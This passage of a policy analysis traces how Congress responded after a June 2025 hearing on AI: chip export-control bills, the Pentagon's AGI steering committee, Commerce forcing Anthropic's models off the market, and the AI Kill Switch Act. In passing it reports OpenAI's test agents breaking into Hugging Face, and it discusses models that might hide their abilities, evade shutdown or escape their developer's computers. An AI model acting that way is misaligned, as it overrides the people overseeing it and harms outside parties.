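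Moulton took up the subject a few minutes later, saying that social media was 20 years old and Congress was only now recognizing its dangers. If states lost all power to regulate AI, he said, Congress could not learn from what they tried. Supporters of the moratorium said it would help companies like Clark's, but Clark replied that without a federal framework the country should "retain optionality to do something at the State level".

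Early on 1 July 2025, six days after the hearing, the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removing it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, as sponsors of the amendment.

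There is no evidence that the hearing influenced this vote. The hearing took place in the House, which had already passed the budget bill with the moratorium in it. Senate opposition to the moratorium was also well advanced. On the day of the hearing, Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and other Republican senators asked their leader to drop the provision, according to Transformer, and three more had said they were unhappy with it.

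Their reported reasons had little to do with the witnesses' testimony. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and objected to risking popular internet grants, since a state that broke the moratorium could have lost federal money for broadband. Blackburn was worried about losing state laws on privacy and children's safety online. She had agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, to cut it from ten years to five and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during the final series of votes, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Cantwell welcomed the result and mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

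Donald Trump and leading Republicans tried again that autumn to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, but negotiators left the measure out in December 2025 after strong resistance from both parties, according to MeriTalk. A year later, none of the three main proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI would have overridden stronger state laws. States kept the powers that Clark had wanted them to keep until there was a federal law, largely because Congress had not passed one.

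### Bills aimed at China

Clark told the sponsors of the No Adversarial AI Act that keeping federal data away from China sounded "eminently sensible", though he wanted to read the details. The bill does not appear to have become law. By November 2026, the concern had spread from government agencies to private business. The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and one other House committee reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese open-weight models. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, they warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

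The Remote Access Security Act, the bill on renting restricted chips through the cloud, made more progress. It would extend export law to "remote access", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Beall recommended it to Hinson as a bill from the previous Congress. FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act* shows that members had already reintroduced it in April 2025, with Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi among the cosponsors, and that a committee approved it 51–0 two days later. The House passed it 369–22 in January 2026, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. A Senate version had been in the same committee since December, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*.

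Moolenaar told the hearing that he and many others had introduced the Chip Security Act, though its formal sponsor in the House was Bill Huizenga, another Michigan Republican. The House left both this bill and the Remote Access Security Act out of its defence bill in September 2025, according to Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). The defence bill did include an amendment from Nunn, who had questioned the witnesses in June, asking the Pentagon to study the tools available for combating "adversarial AI".

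In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Moolenaar said in a statement published by the committee that the bill would "make it harder to steal from us". The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm Foster's account.

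The draft would let companies verify a chip's location by inspecting facilities, collecting statements from the companies that hold the chips, or sending signals to the chip. A smuggler can lie in a statement, so how well verification works would depend largely on which method officials accept.

### Congress and the president disagree about chips

While these bills moved through Congress, the Trump administration was allowing more chips to reach China. It had already granted the H20 licences that alarmed Clark in September 2025, and by late 2026 it was also approving sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that documents showed the administration had approved very large sales to Chinese companies. Clark had told the committee that the competition "fundamentally runs on compute", but the administration's chip policy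 was moving away from what he and Beall had recommended.

Members of both parties responded by trying to take some of the decision about chip sales away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act would ban selling China and other countries of concern chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) reported that by July 2026 senators planned to add the act to their defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The sponsors had shortened the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months to get it included.

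In November, a scandal helped the bills. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, and the company reinstated him less than two weeks later. Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese agent. Before he resigned, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) predicted that the allegations would help the three bills. Members of the China committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee interviewed Huang on 1 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Two days later Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include three export-control bills in the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to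 China* (2026). The scandal may explain how quickly he agreed, but the bills already had broad support months earlier.

Even if the defence bill passes in this form, the administration could still let Chinese companies buy the H200. The bills would not affect how American companies build or test AI.

The China committee's own work followed the same course. In April 2026 it held a hearing on the theft of American AI, with Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator and Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute as witnesses. André Carson of Indiana, who spoke first for the Democrats, called the June 2025 hearing "very important". He took from it that the stakes of competing with China "could not be higher". Carson warned of censorship, surveillance and lost industries if Chinese models won, and said Americans could protect workers,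 communities and civil rights if American models stayed ahead. He did not mention the blackmail test, superintelligence or losing control.

Carson criticized his own government's treatment of Anthropic. He said the Defense Department was trying to put the company out of business over a contract dispute, and that "Killing Claude doesn't help us beat China". He cited competition with China to defend an American AI company from American officials, much as others had cited it to oppose regulation.

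### The first measures on AGI

It is unclear whether Krishnamoorthi introduced his AGI Safety Act. It was not among the three major proposals on frontier AI that Transformer described in December 2026.

Members had already introduced another bill on very powerful AI, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, earlier in June 2025. It would have the National Security Agency write a guide to protecting the most advanced systems from theft by foreign adversaries. Better security can also make it harder for a system to copy itself out of a company's computers. But the bill was aimed at spying, and a company could follow the guide fully and still train a model that resisted correction.

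The defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, did more by requiring the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior officials will develop policy on advanced AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The officials must also track progress towards AGI in the United States and in rival countries. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which says it helped to shape the provision, expects that the country will therefore be "prepared for the AGI moment" and will not fall behind in adopting the technology. The law firm WilmerHale contrasted the act with Trump's AI Action Plan and said the act was "not all gas, no brakes" (*What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025).

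The provision gave the government a reason to watch for AGI, as Beall had wanted, but it did not create the classified testing programme he had asked for. The steering committee is meant to set policy for the armed forces. It does not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to do anything, and Pentagon officials responsible for using AI may not be the best people to decide that a system is too dangerous to use.

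Elsewhere in Congress, members discussed the dangers more than they legislated on them. Beall appeared at the April 2026 House Oversight subcommittee roundtable where Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might lead to destruction. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put "common sense guardrails" in place. Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, did not expect AI to kill anyone in the room, but he called for safety work more directly than Beall did, saying the government should "seriously fund AI safety research".

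### Export controls used on Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to the legal site Lawfare. The government was concerned about the models' ability to hack computer systems. It had no law designed to stop a company from offering a model, so it used export controls. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

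American export rules can treat giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology as an export, even when that person is in the United States. An AI company employs people from many countries and serves customers over the internet without checking their nationality, so it cannot easily block foreign citizens' access while still selling a model to Americans. That may be why an export rule took these models off the market.

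A year after Clark asked the China committee for stronger export controls, the government used export control law against his company, without the agreed tests he thought should come first.

The episode shows why a tool built for competition with China is a poor substitute for a safety law. Export officials decide who may have a technology, and they may have good reason to keep a powerful hacking tool from foreign buyers. But they have no particular procedure for finding out whether a model will obey its developer or deciding what the developer must fix before the model can return. An export rule also does little when a company runs a dangerous model on its own computers domestically, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face the following month.

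A June executive order had meanwhile called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. A company might reasonably prefer a strict law, because it would at least know what the government expected.

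Foreign governments also noticed that Washington could cut off models used around the world. On 22 July, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. The next day, two House members introduced a bill with "kill switch" in its title.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The two members were Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked Beall about the red line in June 2025. Their bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from powerful AI, and generally models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

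These companies would have to be able to slow down, suspend or completely shut down a model, cut off users and suspend risky uses. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order them to use these controls. The response would depend on how serious the danger was, so a model might lose some abilities before the government ordered a full shutdown. After certain incidents, companies would have to report to the department and preserve evidence, including the model's weights.

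A company could owe up to $2 million a day for a violation and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would owe a year's AI revenue after 25 days, while the largest developers could afford to defy an order for longer.

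The government could act if a model tried to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown order, or if its conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. The death and damage thresholds are much lower than those in Anthropic's leaked draft bill, and the secretary could act without first persuading a court.

A "loss-of-control scenario" would also be enough. The bill defines this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to Rozen (2026), *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*. This is much broader than the usual meaning. That has a practical advantage, because a shutdown order is useful only while someone can still carry it out. But the definition might also cover fairly ordinary software failures, and the secretary would have to judge which were serious enough.

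Beall's organization, the AI Policy Network, supported the bill. So did Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction. Beall said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers able to shut down their agents would release products sooner and win customers. Clark had made almost the same argument to Johnson, using seat belts as the analogy, but Beall used it to support a legal requirement.

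ControlAI's Connor Leahy called the bill "a great step in the right direction" but said superintelligence would need more work. This is fair, because a developer cannot use a kill switch on a copy running on someone else's computers, whether the model's weights were openly released or the AI escaped. Officials also have to know that something is wrong before a kill switch can help.

The bill may also fail to cover models in internal testing. Lieu's office said the bill would address the Hugging Face break-in and future incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue", but the agents in that break-in were in an internal test. If the final law covered only models that a company had put on sale, it would miss cases like this one.

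### Other proposals in December 2026

By early December 2026, several more ambitious proposals were before Congress, but none had become law. Transformer counted three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go further.

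| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Evaluations and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to others, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
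| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Emergency power to slow down or shut down a model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders (I), Rep. Casar (D) | A pause in advanced development and a permanent ban on superintelligence |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to what Beall had asked for, because government staff could examine a system before the public could use it. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If it had passed that month, they would have started in mid-2028, about a year and a half after the latest date Clark had given for powerful AI.

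*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty". Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI. Read strictly, the definition might cover some systems already in use. Under the bill, American policy would also be to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". This use of export controls is very different from Moolenaar's, because the aim would be to stop everyone, including Americans, from building superintelligence.

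The kill-switch bill was less ambitious but gained a well-placed advocate. In November, House Democrats chose Lieu to chair their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers before the new Congress met in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill not passed by then expires. The chip bills were in a better position, because Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than 50 years.

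### The hearing or the incidents?

Moran, a Republican, came to support rules that bind American companies and sponsored one himself. Fourteen members questioned the witnesses in June 2025, and he is the only one listed in the table as a main sponsor. The others may have supported these bills less visibly.

But the triggers that Politico listed for his bill do not include automated research, the red line he had agreed on with Beall. The bill would let the government act when a model misbehaves or does serious harm, but it would not require anyone to check what a company's models were doing in its research. It also would not require the outside verification that Khanna had proposed, which could find a fault before an emergency.

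Moran and Lieu introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in by its agents. Lieu cited both the break-in and the restrictions on Anthropic's models as reasons for the bill. Politico reported that the break-in had also led other lawmakers to push for mandatory testing and incident reports.

But in June 2026, before the break-in, Moran had already introduced a bill to create a federal framework for reporting AI incidents. Two days would also have been very little time to write the kill-switch bill and gather support from four organizations. The break-in more likely affected when he and Lieu announced the kill-switch bill, and how many people paid attention, than whether they wrote it.

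The June 2026 bill does not prove that the hearing changed Moran's mind. He was already concerned about automated research before the hearing, and the bill came a year later, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release. By then, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had presented their own plan for similar risks, though neither had questioned the witnesses at the hearing. Beall's answer may have strengthened Moran's interest in the subject, and Beall's organization was ready to support the bill when it came.

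The incidents of 2026 seem to have mattered more to Congress as a whole than the hearing did. In the year after the hearing, the only clear advance in law on AGI was a committee inside the Pentagon. Members began proposing powers to stop American developers after advanced models had alarmed security officials and AI agents had broken into a real company.
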